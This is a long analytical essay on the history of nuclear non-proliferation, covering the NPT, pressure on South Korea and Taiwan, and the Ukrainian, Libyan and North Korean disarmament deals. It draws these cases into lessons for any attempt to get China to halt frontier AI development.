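By agreeing to extend the treaty permanently, the non-nuclear states gave up the pressure they could apply at each renewal, and in return they got mostly statements of intent. Countries signed the test ban in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. Talks on banning the production of bomb material never properly began. This closely fits Fearon's argument, since the nuclear states had less reason to follow through once they had the permanent extension. Renewing the treaty for fixed periods might not have helped much, however, because a country that feared its neighbours would have hesitated to let the treaty lapse just to punish Washington.

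At the 2000 review conference, the nuclear states went further, agreeing to thirteen practical steps towards disarmament and giving an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. One of the steps was to preserve the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

Some of the frustrated countries then pursued a ban on nuclear weapons for all states. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021 and has more than seventy parties. The nuclear states and nearly all their allies boycotted the talks, so the treaty currently binds only countries that had already renounced the weapons.

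New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, to 1,550 deployed warheads each on 700 missiles and bombers. It ended on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia had offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year, though without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but let the deadline pass, and he wanted the next treaty to include China.

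NPT members met in New York less than three months later. After four weeks, on 22 May, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put his final draft to a decision. It was the third review conference in a row to fail. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that a major reason was a sentence stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-safeguarded nuclear facilities.

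The failure is therefore weak evidence that the dispute over disarmament is breaking the treaty, but the changes to the draft are stronger evidence. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear states, while quarrelling in public, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. According to the United Nations, the first draft included the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, but the last draft omitted it. The last draft also omitted passages on the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START and the expansion of arsenals. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blamed the failure on both the Iran war and the five states' resistance to serious talk about disarmament.

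The presidents of the United States, China and Russia discussed nuclear weapons at an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) pointed out that the five nuclear states have had such a dialogue since 2010, and that the three are still not negotiating arms control.

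All 191 parties remain bound by the treaty, at least formally, and its next review is due in 2031. The nuclear states still have not disarmed after more than half a century, yet hardly any country has left. That is hard to explain if countries joined mainly because they expected disarmament.

### Why so many countries accepted

The simplest explanation for why most of these states renounced nuclear weapons is that they had nothing to give up. About thirty states have seriously explored nuclear weapons, and well over a hundred never had a programme. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, lists Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco among those that ratified quickly and would probably have settled for less than the treaty offered, because peace with their neighbours and access to fuel for a research reactor were enough for them.

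To explain the others too, Verdier modelled what it takes to get a state to renounce the bomb. Two neighbouring rivals each decide whether to arm, and the bomb costs *c* to build. If only one arms, it gets *z − c* and its rival gets *−z*, where *z* measures how intense the rivalry is. If both arm, their bombs cancel out and each loses *c*. If neither does, both get zero. The superpowers offer a reward *a* to a state that renounces the bomb and threaten a punishment *d* if it stays out of the treaty.

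Suppose the rival stays out of the treaty. Joining then gives *−z + a*, and refusing gives *−c − d*. If the rival joins, joining gives *a* and refusing gives *z − c − d*. In both cases the state should join when

*a + d ≥ z − c*

If *z* is 5 and *c* is 2, the reward and the punishment together must be worth at least 3. If the rivalry is mild enough that *z* is below *c*, the state would not have built a bomb anyway and needs no reward. The superpowers spend less by offering everyone the same modest treaty, adding private deals for countries with middling rivalries, and punishing those that would require too large a reward. Verdier reports that the membership data fit this pattern. NATO and Warsaw Pact countries, which already had a superpower's protection, were mostly ready to sign at once, while India, Pakistan and Israel never signed.

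American protection clearly helped persuade states to renounce nuclear weapons. Norway, a NATO member, dropped the nuclear option, while neutral Sweden kept a programme until 1972. But protection was not always enough. Britain and France built bombs despite having it, and Washington later had to press South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programmes.

A third explanation is that each country wanted its neighbours bound. Verdier's formula gives this little weight. A rival's signature makes a state safer, but it doesn't reduce what the state must be offered to sign, because the state would gain as much from arming either way. Some governments evidently reasoned differently. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans that Sweden could build a bomb quickly but had no wish to, and that its choice would depend on whether West Germany got one. A treaty that binds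 the neighbour gives such a country most of what it wants in return for signing. Poland and the Soviet Union also wanted West Germany bound. The same logic explains why India refused to sign, since the treaty exempted China, the neighbour it feared most.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman give the superpowers a larger role. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) they argue that wide non-proliferation was possible only because Washington and Moscow colluded to coerce some states, and that this was feasible only because most of the others complied voluntarily. Both parts of the theory fit the negotiating record, and Rusk's remark to Gromyko about influencing other countries is close to an admission of collusion. The historian Francis Gavin argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that American policy was older and broader than the deal with Moscow,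 and used guarantees, sanctions, export controls and threats on friends and enemies alike.

The two accounts differ over whether the United States needed a partner. It mostly acted alone when it disciplined its own allies, which favours Gavin's account, but it would have done much the same if the superpowers had divided the work and each policed its own side. Pakistan is a better test. In the 1980s the United States wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan, and it kept sending aid while Pakistan worked on a bomb, although American officials knew about the programme and disliked it. The United States became less strict when its rivalry with the Soviet Union intensified, as Coe and Vaynman would expect.

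These explanations cover different countries, so they can all be true. Voluntary restraint accounts for most of the membership, and security guarantees account for the rich allies that could have built bombs. Coercion matters in a few hard cases. The promise of disarmament probably made signing easier to defend at home, but few governments seem to have relied on it for their safety.

### The superpowers did not ask each other to stop

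In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union asked other countries to forgo nuclear weapons. Neither asked the other to disarm while it kept its own weapons, and the treaty would have failed if either had. This is the most important fact about the treaty for judging a one-sided halt in AI, in which the leader asks its rival to stop.

When the nuclear states wanted restraint from each other, they negotiated mutual terms. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by an American research organisation, describes their moratorium on nuclear tests. In March 1958 the Soviets announced that they would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. All three rushed to complete more tests before the moratorium began that autumn. It lasted nearly three years, until the Soviets resumed testing. New START also set the same ceilings for the United States and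 Russia.

The United States once considered stopping a rival that was close to its first bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about joint action to limit China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. China tested a bomb the next year, and the treaty later set its cutoff date after that test, so China counted as a nuclear power.

If the United States demanded that China halt frontier AI, it would be making the demand of its nearest competitor. In Verdier's terms, *z* would be about as large as it can get, and the reward and punishment would have to rise with it. Punishment would also be harder to carry out. In 1968 a country that defied one superpower could not count on the other for help. Today the United States would have to enforce an AI halt on China without a partner of similar power, and China would be the country most able to help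 others evade it. The NPT also classified states by an unmistakable event, a nuclear explosion, and AI development has no obvious equivalent.

A closer parallel to the treaty would be an agreement in which the United States and China both kept frontier AI and jointly asked other countries not to develop it. China would then be in the position the Soviet Union held in 1968. Such a deal might limit the number of countries developing frontier AI, but it would not slow the United States or China.

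Nuclear weapons also provide a more recent example of how China responds to limits while it is behind. The Los Angeles Times put China's arsenal at over 600 warheads, up from 200 in 2020 but still far below the American and Russian arsenals. The United States now wants all three countries to negotiate together. At the 2026 conference, China's chief disarmament official, Sun Xiaobo, said that China had no interest in the American proposal and called it an attempt to shift onto others the "special and primary responsibilities" of the country with the largest arsenal. The proposal was only for talks and would not have required China to give up any warheads.

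## South Korea and Taiwan: programmes stopped under pressure from an ally that kept its own weapons

Unlike most countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, South Korea and Taiwan had nuclear weapons programmes to stop. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States made both give them up while it kept more than 20,000 warheads. These are the closest cases to a one-sided halt that a leader demanded and got. But in both cases the United States also protected the state it was pressing.

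### South Korea's programme and the French plant

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw a division from South Korea, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. President Park Chung-hee objected strongly. Washington had responded cautiously to crises with North Korea in 1968 and 1969, and he began to doubt that the Americans would stay. In the early 1970s he started a secret weapons programme called Project 890. The fall of South Vietnam in 1975 may have strengthened his resolve, according to *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified American records.

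South Korea's main difficulty was getting plutonium, which can be chemically separated from used reactor fuel by reprocessing. A 1956 agreement barred it from reprocessing American-supplied fuel without Washington's consent. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) reports that American opposition ended South Korea's approaches to American and Japanese firms in 1972, so it turned to France and signed a contract for a reprocessing plant in April 1975. It was also negotiating to buy Canadian reactors, which run on natural uranium and so did not need American fuel.

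South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty that same spring, largely because Canada had made this a condition of the reactor sale. The treaty committed it not to build a bomb, but at about the same time it ordered a plant that could supply the material for one. Its ambassador in Washington said the plant was too small for weapons. American officials replied that a year of uninterrupted operation could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating".

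### What Washington threatened

In August 1975 the United States asked South Korea to cancel the French contract. The clearest threat was that South Korea would not get the American credit it wanted for Kori II, its second American-built power reactor. A State Department memorandum published by the National Security Archive put the credit at $249 million. The chairman of the House committee responsible had already warned that the loan would probably not go ahead if Seoul kept the French plant. This made the threat more believable, because Congress might block the loan even if the administration wanted to be lenient.

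Washington also threatened to end cooperation on civil nuclear power. It insisted on its veto over reprocessing American fuel, and Seoul accepted this. The threat to the alliance was less definite. According to another memorandum in the National Security Archive's collection, American officials planned to tell the South Koreans that cancelling was important to "our overall bilateral relationship". In May 1976, after the cancellation, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld went further, telling his South Korean counterpart that the United States would review all its relations with South Korea if Seoul insisted on nuclear weapons.

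In return, the Americans offered to support a plant shared by several countries in the region, if Japan and others agreed that it made commercial sense. Two White House officials, Lodal and Elliott, described the threat and the offer to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that July in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*. They were unimpressed with the plan because it did not address Park's reason for wanting a bomb. They wrote that South Korea felt it needed a long-term nuclear guarantee, which the United States was unable to provide.

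South Korean officials refused throughout the autumn. They resented that Japan was buying a much larger plant from France without American objection. Richard Sneider, the American ambassador in Seoul, replied that Japan was not on the border with North Korea. In the spring Sneider had advised his government against "pussy-footing", but by September he was reluctant to confront Park and wanted to look for a compromise.

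South Korea offered to give American technicians unlimited access to the plutonium plant. Washington was not interested, because, as one State Department official explained, it worried about having such a plant in South Korea at all, however good the inspections were. Inspectors could not stop a government from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and keeping the plant.

### Why Park gave way

Kissinger decided in December 1975 to increase the pressure, and Park cancelled the contract in January 1976. Choi and Lee argue that the decisive change took place in France. While the United States threatened South Korea, it offered France help with ballistic missiles and an advanced computer. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted that help more than the sale, and he put off approving the plant. In December the French company told the South Koreans that Giscard doubted their intentions were peaceful.

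Seoul had resisted American threats for about four months by then, which supports Choi and Lee's argument. But the South Korean ambassador had admitted in October that his government might have to cancel if Washington insisted. The threats and the French delay came so close together that it is hard to say whether either would have been enough alone. Still, if France had not cooperated with Washington, Park could have obtained the plant and dared Washington to carry out its threats against an ally facing North Korea.

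### How long the assurance lasted

Park's most important compensation was President Gerald Ford's assurance that American troops and nuclear weapons would stay in South Korea. The two governments also discussed further help with civil nuclear power in February and June 1976, but did not revise their nuclear agreement.

Ford lost the election that November to Jimmy Carter, who had campaigned on withdrawing American ground troops from South Korea. According to a CIA report described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Park suspended the whole weapons programme in December 1976, but some of the work continued afterwards, partly in response to the planned withdrawal. This is a clear example of the danger of the interim period, because South Korea had cancelled the plant on Ford's assurances, and within about a year his successor was preparing to withdraw the troops,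 as Park had feared.

Carter eventually dropped his plan to withdraw US troops, and South Korea never built a bomb. In *Atomic Assurance*, a study of how alliances affect the spread of nuclear weapons, Lanoszka (2018) notes that the country was still violating inspection rules in the early 1980s.

South Korea accepted IAEA inspections of its nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States kept its veto over reprocessing American-supplied fuel. South Korea had no right to inspect anything American in return.

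The American veto is still in dispute fifty years later. A 2015 agreement allowed South Korea to do some reprocessing and to enrich uranium up to 20 percent, but it still needed American consent. The *ROK US Policy Brief* (2026) from IPUS, a research institute at Seoul National University, reports that the United States endorsed South Korean nuclear-powered submarines and supported civil enrichment and reprocessing at a summit in Gyeongju in October 2025. The United States also reaffirmed its promise to defend South Korea with nuclear weapons.

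The joint fact sheet took several weeks to appear. It tied US support for enrichment and reprocessing to the existing nuclear agreement and US law, though some South Koreans had expected a full endorsement. By the summer of 2026 it was still unclear whether the two governments had the same plan in mind. The submarines complicate matters because the rules allow a country to take fuel for naval reactors out of routine inspection.

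### Taiwan's pledge of 1976

Taiwan began its programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964, when its leaders doubted that American protection would prevent a nuclear attack. It bought a research reactor from Canada similar to the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. According to the Taipei Times (1999), the CIA concluded in 1974 that Taiwan was running its nuclear programme with a weapon "clearly in mind" and could make a device in about five years.

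The United States secretly pressed Taiwan's leaders in 1976, 1977 and 1978. On 14 September 1976, after IAEA inspectors had found signs of weapons-related work, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that Taiwan would not reprocess spent fuel, but the reactor kept running. In 1977, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein In Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016), inspectors caught Taiwan trying to use the reactor's spent fuel outside the facility, which broke the inspection rules.

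Washington then demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, end its reprocessing work and give up the plutonium it had already separated. Taiwan complied, and the reactor later started up again. In 1978 American officials returned with suspicions about enrichment research. They mainly threatened to end civil nuclear cooperation, which Taiwan needed because it was building American power reactors that ran on American fuel. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* describes how Taiwan, despite its dependence, kept Washington unsure whether it had really stopped.

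Taiwan faced more intrusive inspections than most countries. After it lost its IAEA seat to Beijing, the agency kept inspecting it under an arrangement that included the United States, and American experts made their own visits. In return, Taiwan got little beyond keeping the reactors, fuel and protection it already had.

Taiwan later lost part of its American protection. On 1 January 1979 the United States recognised the government in Beijing and gave a year's notice that it was ending its defence treaty with Taiwan. That formal guarantee lapsed at the end of the year, a little over three years after Chiang's promise. Congress provided for continued arms sales but did not commit the United States to fight.

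### The defection of Chang Hsien-yi

Taiwan continued secret weapons work in the 1980s. Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, one of the programme's leading engineers, was a CIA informant, and in January 1988 he defected to the United States. Experts cited in Cheung's CNN report, *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, think Taiwan was close to a bomb. Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, also died that January. The United States pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, and Taiwan shut down the research reactor and ended the programme.

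The 1976 promise and the 1988 closure differed mainly in what Taiwan had left afterwards. After 1976 it still had a reactor that made suitable plutonium and people who knew how to use it. After 1988 it would have needed to build or buy another reactor, which would have been hard to hide. The closure also took a spy inside the programme, after twelve years of inspections and American visits had not settled the matter.

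### Why the American arsenal helped

American nuclear weapons gave South Korea a reason to stop its programme, whereas in a race between rivals the leader's weapons are the main reason the other side will not stop. Park told the *Washington Post* in June 1975 that if the American nuclear umbrella went away, "we have to start developing our nuclear capability to save ourselves". He was using the threat to bargain, but the logic was sound. If the United States had offered to disarm alongside him, he would have had more reason to want a bomb, because North Korea's ally China already had one.

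Equal treatment mattered much less in Seoul than it had in Moscow in 1946. The South Koreans complained constantly about discrimination, but they compared their treatment with Japan's.

The American arsenal helped only while South Korea believed the United States would use it to defend the country, and that belief was fragile. Lanoszka describes a 1977 meeting where a South Korean nuclear scientist proposed that Washington extend to his country the same nuclear umbrella it gave Japan. The American ambassador was baffled, since South Korea already had the umbrella and American nuclear weapons on its soil. Lanoszka argues that allies judge such promises mostly by the troops stationed with them, rather than by the nuclear weapons. Taiwan's experience fits this argument. American forces there shrank through the 1970s and then left, and Taiwan's nuclear programme proved harder to end than South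 Korea's.

### When pressure on an ally works

Researchers disagree about which threat makes an ally give up a nuclear weapons programme. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy studied West Germany from 1954 to 1969 and concluded that security guarantees alone may not be enough. The protector may also have to threaten to withdraw its military protection if the ally pursues nuclear weapons.

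Lanoszka finds this puzzling, because if fear of abandonment drives an ally to want a bomb, a threat to abandon it should make it want one more. One answer is that a bomb takes years to build, and an ally that lost American protection at the start would face its enemies for those years without a weapon of its own. If so, the threat should work best on an ally that is exposed and far from a bomb, as South Korea was in 1975, and less well on an ally that has nearly finished building its bomb.

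In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have deterred countries from starting weapons programmes but have failed to halt those already under way. The deterrent effect is hard to see because countries that depend heavily on the United States expect to be punished and never begin. The countries that do begin, and so end up under sanctions, are mostly those that think they can withstand them.

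*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) helps explain why a reactor loan gave such useful leverage. A country with civil nuclear plants attracts monitoring that can expose a weapons programme and has more to lose from sanctions, and both were true of South Korea.

Lanoszka accepts that an ally's economic and technological dependence is the best lever a protector has, but he thinks the United States gets too much credit for stopping these programmes. South Korea and Taiwan both resumed suspicious activities after Washington had apparently stopped them. South Korea's programme was also easy to stop because it had not got far. Washington worked quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan, so it is debatable how much other governments learned from the two cases. Lanoszka concludes that deterring an ally's interest in nuclear weapons is easier than eliminating it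 later.

The two cases support Lanoszka on relapses. They also support him on the means of pressure, since the threats American officials spelled out most carefully concerned loans, fuel and technology. It is less clear that this pressure would have worked without the alliance. South Korea and Taiwan could keep their reactors and give up their bomb programmes because the United States provided at least most of their defence.

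### When the target is an adversary

An adversary has no American protection to lose, so the United States cannot use the threat Gerzhoy describes, and the leader's arsenal is part of the danger the adversary faces. Burr (2007) drew a similar lesson when the United States was trying to stop Iran's nuclear programme. He called the campaign against Taiwan a success, but thought it gave little reason to expect quick success with Iran.

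Several other conditions would also be missing in a demand that China halt frontier AI:

- South Korea and Taiwan needed American fuel and credit. China does need some foreign technology, especially advanced chips and the machines that make them, but it has a large industry of its own and is working to need less.
- Washington could bring France and Canada into line because they were its allies and wanted things from it. A Chinese halt would require cooperation from suppliers inside China.
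- American officials could meet South Korean scientists, and Taiwan admitted American experts to its laboratories. Beijing would treat a similar request as a demand to open up to its main military rival.
- Both allied programmes were at an early stage when the pressure began, whereas Chinese companies already build advanced models and sell them.

That leaves economic pressure on a programme already under way. Miller finds that sanctions have failed in such cases since the late 1970s. His evidence comes from nuclear weapons programmes. China has far more trade to lose than most of the countries he studied, but also far more ability to retaliate.

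Miller (2019) recommended that sanctions relief be prompt and meaningful, and that Washington sometimes also lift penalties unrelated to the nuclear dispute, so that sanctions stay useful in bargaining. Even an ally like South Korea had reason to doubt American promises after 1976. An adversary would have those doubts from the start, without American troops on its soil to reassure it.

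## Ukraine, Libya and North Korea: who moves first when a programme is given up in steps

South Korea and Taiwan could give up their bomb programmes partly because the United States was defending them. Ukraine, Libya and North Korea had no such alliance, so the order of the steps mattered more to them. Ukraine sent its warheads to Russia in monthly shipments and received reactor fuel in exchange. Libya handed over nearly everything within a few months and received most of its reward afterwards. North Korea froze its reactors and would have dismantled them only at the end of the process.

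### The arsenal Ukraine inherited

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, along with 176 long-range missiles, 44 bombers and some 2,500 smaller tactical warheads. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), a history by a former American diplomat, explains why these weapons were of limited use to Kyiv. The Russian and Ukrainian governments said that launching a missile required orders from both Moscow and the Ukrainian president. Ukrainian troops guarded the stored warheads, but Russia had removed their firing devices.

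Ukrainian officials briefly considered keeping some of the weapons. Officers of the missile force told them that the warheads would last 10 to 15 years at most, and that Ukraine had no test site or infrastructure for replacing them. Building that infrastructure would cost billions of dollars. The government did not publicise this review, perhaps because doing so would have weakened its bargaining position. Many of the weapons would reach the end of their service life by about 2000, so Ukraine was bargaining with an asset that was losing value.

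Ukraine gave up its tactical warheads first, shipping them to Russia. In March 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk stopped the shipments, objecting that nobody could assure him Russia was dismantling the weapons. They resumed within about a month, after Moscow agreed to let Ukrainians observe the dismantling. By early May nearly all the tactical warheads had left, but Ukraine had received nothing for the uranium in them and spent the next two years seeking compensation.

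Kyiv wanted to settle who would protect its borders, who would pay for the uranium and for destroying the missiles, and how the work would be done before it gave up the strategic warheads. At first Washington refused to pay for dismantling until Ukraine's parliament ratified the relevant treaties. In June 1993 it relented and offered to start paying once Ukraine began taking warheads off its missiles. A separate deal with Russia collapsed in September. In November the parliament ratified the START I arms treaty, but with conditions, one of which implied that Ukraine had to eliminate only 42 percent of the warheads.

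### Warheads for reactor fuel

Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk settled most of the sequence for Ukraine in the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994). Within ten months, Russia would deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would ship at least 200 warheads to Russia, where Ukrainian representatives would monitor their dismantling. Ukraine would then ship the remaining warheads over the same period in which Russia delivered the remaining fuel. The United States promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling and advanced Russia $60 million, since the Russian atomic ministry could not easily afford to make the fuel before being paid.

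The presidents put two awkward points in private letters instead of the published text. Kravchuk promised to remove every warhead by 1 June 1996, and Yeltsin promised compensation for the tactical weapons already removed. The following month, Russian and Ukrainian officials agreed monthly schedules for deliveries by each side and a write-off of $400–520 million in Ukrainian debt.

Ukraine sent the first 60 warheads to Russia in March 1994. It complained that Russia was slow to send fuel in return, but began receiving some in April. Ukraine gave up 1,900 warheads over the 27 months to the end of May 1996, an average of about 70 a month. If Russia had stopped delivering fuel, Ukraine could have stopped its trains after losing roughly that many. A dispute over the debt write-off threatened the final shipments in May 1996, while Ukraine still had some warheads to hold back. The two governments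 resolved it, and the last trains left on 31 May.

This is the best example among these cases of two sides matching their steps. It worked partly because warheads and fuel are easy to count, and because a third country was willing to lend money when one side couldn't pay for its step.

### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

Protection was harder to deliver in instalments. In July 1993 Ukraine proposed a treaty guaranteeing its security, and American officials refused. According to Lawfare, one publicly available draft would have created a binding duty to consult about helping Ukraine and imposing sanctions on an aggressor. In English, "guarantee" suggested a commitment to fight, but Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both "guarantee" and "assurance". American negotiators therefore stated for the record that this word was to mean "assurance" wherever it appeared.

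On 5 December 1994 Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state, and the United States, Britain and Russia signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum. The three powers reaffirmed commitments to:

- respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders;
- refrain from threatening or using force against it;
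- refrain from economic coercion;
- seek immediate Security Council action if it suffered or faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used";
- refrain from using nuclear weapons against it, with an exception for attacks it made alongside a nuclear power.

All four signatories also agreed to consult if a question arose about these commitments, but none promised to defend Ukraine or to impose sanctions on a signatory that broke them. Russia could veto any Security Council action. American officials had told the Ukrainians that the United States would respond if Russia broke its promises, but would not send troops. They never discussed what the response would be.

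Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* (2014) reports that Ukraine had not invoked the Budapest Memorandum by January 2014, even when Russia used trade sanctions in 2013 to stop it signing an agreement with the European Union. Weeks later Russia seized Crimea and then fought in the Donbas. Ukraine asked for consultations, but the Russian foreign minister would not meet his Ukrainian counterpart. President Vladimir Putin argued that Ukraine's revolution had produced a new state to which Russia owed nothing under the memorandum. In February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion.

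*Budapest Memorandum Myths* (2024), published by CISAC, a Stanford research centre, argues that Russia violated the memorandum but the United States and Britain did not, since neither had promised to fight. The memorandum's text supports that. The essay treats more than $100 billion in American aid over three years as consistent with what officials had said in 1993–94. But the aid depended on the governments of the day and came after the invasion began, so it was a poor substitute for a deterrent.

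People disagree about whether Ukraine made a bad bargain. The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) concludes from declassified records that Kyiv bargained hard and traded deteriorating warheads for fuel, debt relief and international standing. Lawfare stresses the pressure on Ukraine and the imbalance of power, and reports that Secretary of State James Baker once lost his temper with the Ukrainian foreign minister. Both accounts can be right. Ukraine's 1,900 warheads would have expired by 2014, so the common comparison between a disarmed Ukraine that year and one with a working arsenal is misleading. To replace them, Ukraine would have needed to build a new weapons industry during an economic collapse, probably without Western aid and possibly under Russian attack.

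Ukraine might have been better off holding out for stronger security terms. CISAC thinks the United States and Britain would have refused and the talks would have stalled, but nobody tested this because neither the Americans nor the Ukrainians foresaw what Russia would do.

The same dispute over who moves first has returned in the talks on ending the war. The Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky wants the guarantees written down now, while Washington wants to include them in the final peace deal. Antena 3's *Putin a acceptat, în privat, ca Ucraina să primească garanții de securitate* quotes a Russian deputy foreign minister insisting that Kyiv give up joining NATO before anyone discusses guarantees. In Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty pledges anymore*, Ukraine's foreign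 minister called the memorandum a synonym for a failed security arrangement.

### Libya gives up its programme at once

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The announcement followed nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. In October, Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which made the nuclear programme hard to deny.

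Libya had bought centrifuges, uranium and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, but it was still far from a bomb, and much of the equipment was in boxes. In January 2004 American aircraft flew out the weapon designs and the most sensitive parts. A ship took most of the rest in March, and Russia took back a stock of highly enriched reactor fuel. American, British and international inspectors could see nearly everything leave, but Libya had no comparable way to check on its partners.

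The United States rewarded Libya in stages. It lifted its travel ban in February 2004 and most trade sanctions in April, and released frozen assets in September. It restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006, more than two years after most of the equipment had left the country. Libyan officials complained that the rewards were slow and small. In November 2009 Libya, which by then had little else to withhold, delayed returning its last few kilograms of highly enriched uranium to Russia for about a month, partly out of frustration with the United States.

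Officials in George W. Bush's administration credited the invasion of Iraq with frightening Libya into the deal. Others point out that Libyan envoys had offered concessions on weapons in secret talks in 1999, when sanctions were already hurting the country. Libya made its overture in March 2003, just as the invasion was beginning, so fear probably affected the timing more than the decision itself.

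In February 2011 Libyans rose against their leader, Muammar Gaddafi. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and a NATO air campaign helped the rebels, who killed Gaddafi that October. The United States, Britain and France did not attack him over the weapons he had surrendered, and they had not promised in the 2003 deal to stay out of a civil war. But they would probably have been much more cautious about bombing a government with nuclear weapons, though it is doubtful that Libya could have built one by 2011.

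In March 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament deal as a trick to weaken the country before attacking it, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for shipping his equipment to the West. In 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea, meaning the rapid removal of its whole programme. North Korea reacted furiously. Trump said he had something else in mind, but added that North Korea would probably meet Libya's fate if there was no deal.

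*Ukraine cannot risk another Budapest Memorandum as Trump delays guarantees*, a 2026 Khaleej Times commentary, argues that a Ukrainian settlement without guarantees would give Iranians who want to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty their strongest example since Libya. Such references to Libya are weaker evidence about motives than they appear. North Korea had tested two bombs before NATO intervened in Libya, so Gaddafi's fall cannot explain why it built them. His fall may help explain why North Korea will not accept a deal that follows the same order of steps as Libya's.

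### The Agreed Framework of 1994, step by step

American and North Korean negotiators signed the *Agreed Framework* in Geneva on 21 October 1994, after a crisis in which Washington had considered bombing the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. North Korea had a small reactor there, a plant for extracting plutonium and about 8,000 used fuel rods. It was also building two larger reactors.

The bargain offered new reactors in place of the old. As the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* describes it, Washington would arrange for two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors, a type less useful for making bombs. The duties fell due in this order:

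1. Within a month North Korea froze the reactor, the plutonium plant and all construction, under the eyes of IAEA inspectors.
2. Within three months the United States began supplying heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, and both sides were to start lowering barriers to trade.
3. An international consortium would build much of the first light-water reactor, with 2003 as the target for finishing the project.
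4. Before the key nuclear parts arrived, North Korea would let the IAEA make whatever inspections it needed to account for plutonium produced in the past.
5. As the parts arrived, the used fuel rods would leave the country.
6. North Korea would dismantle the old reactors, finishing when the second new one was complete.

North Korea's early steps were reversible. Until the new reactor was well advanced, it kept the buildings and the fuel rods, and it kept its past plutonium work secret. To protect itself, the United States withheld the new reactor's essential parts until inspectors had finished their work. The United States kept its own nuclear arsenal throughout, and it promised formal assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

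North Korean officials could see in writing that one of the American promises depended on Congress. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) pledged "the full powers of my office" to see that North Korea got the reactors and the oil. If the arrangements failed for reasons beyond North Korea's control, he would provide both from the United States, "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress". Within three weeks, Republicans had won control of both chambers.

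### Who broke the Agreed Framework?

The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted officials in Pyongyang with evidence of a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The Americans reported that the North Koreans admitted to the programme, but Pyongyang later denied admitting it. In November the consortium suspended the oil shipments. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

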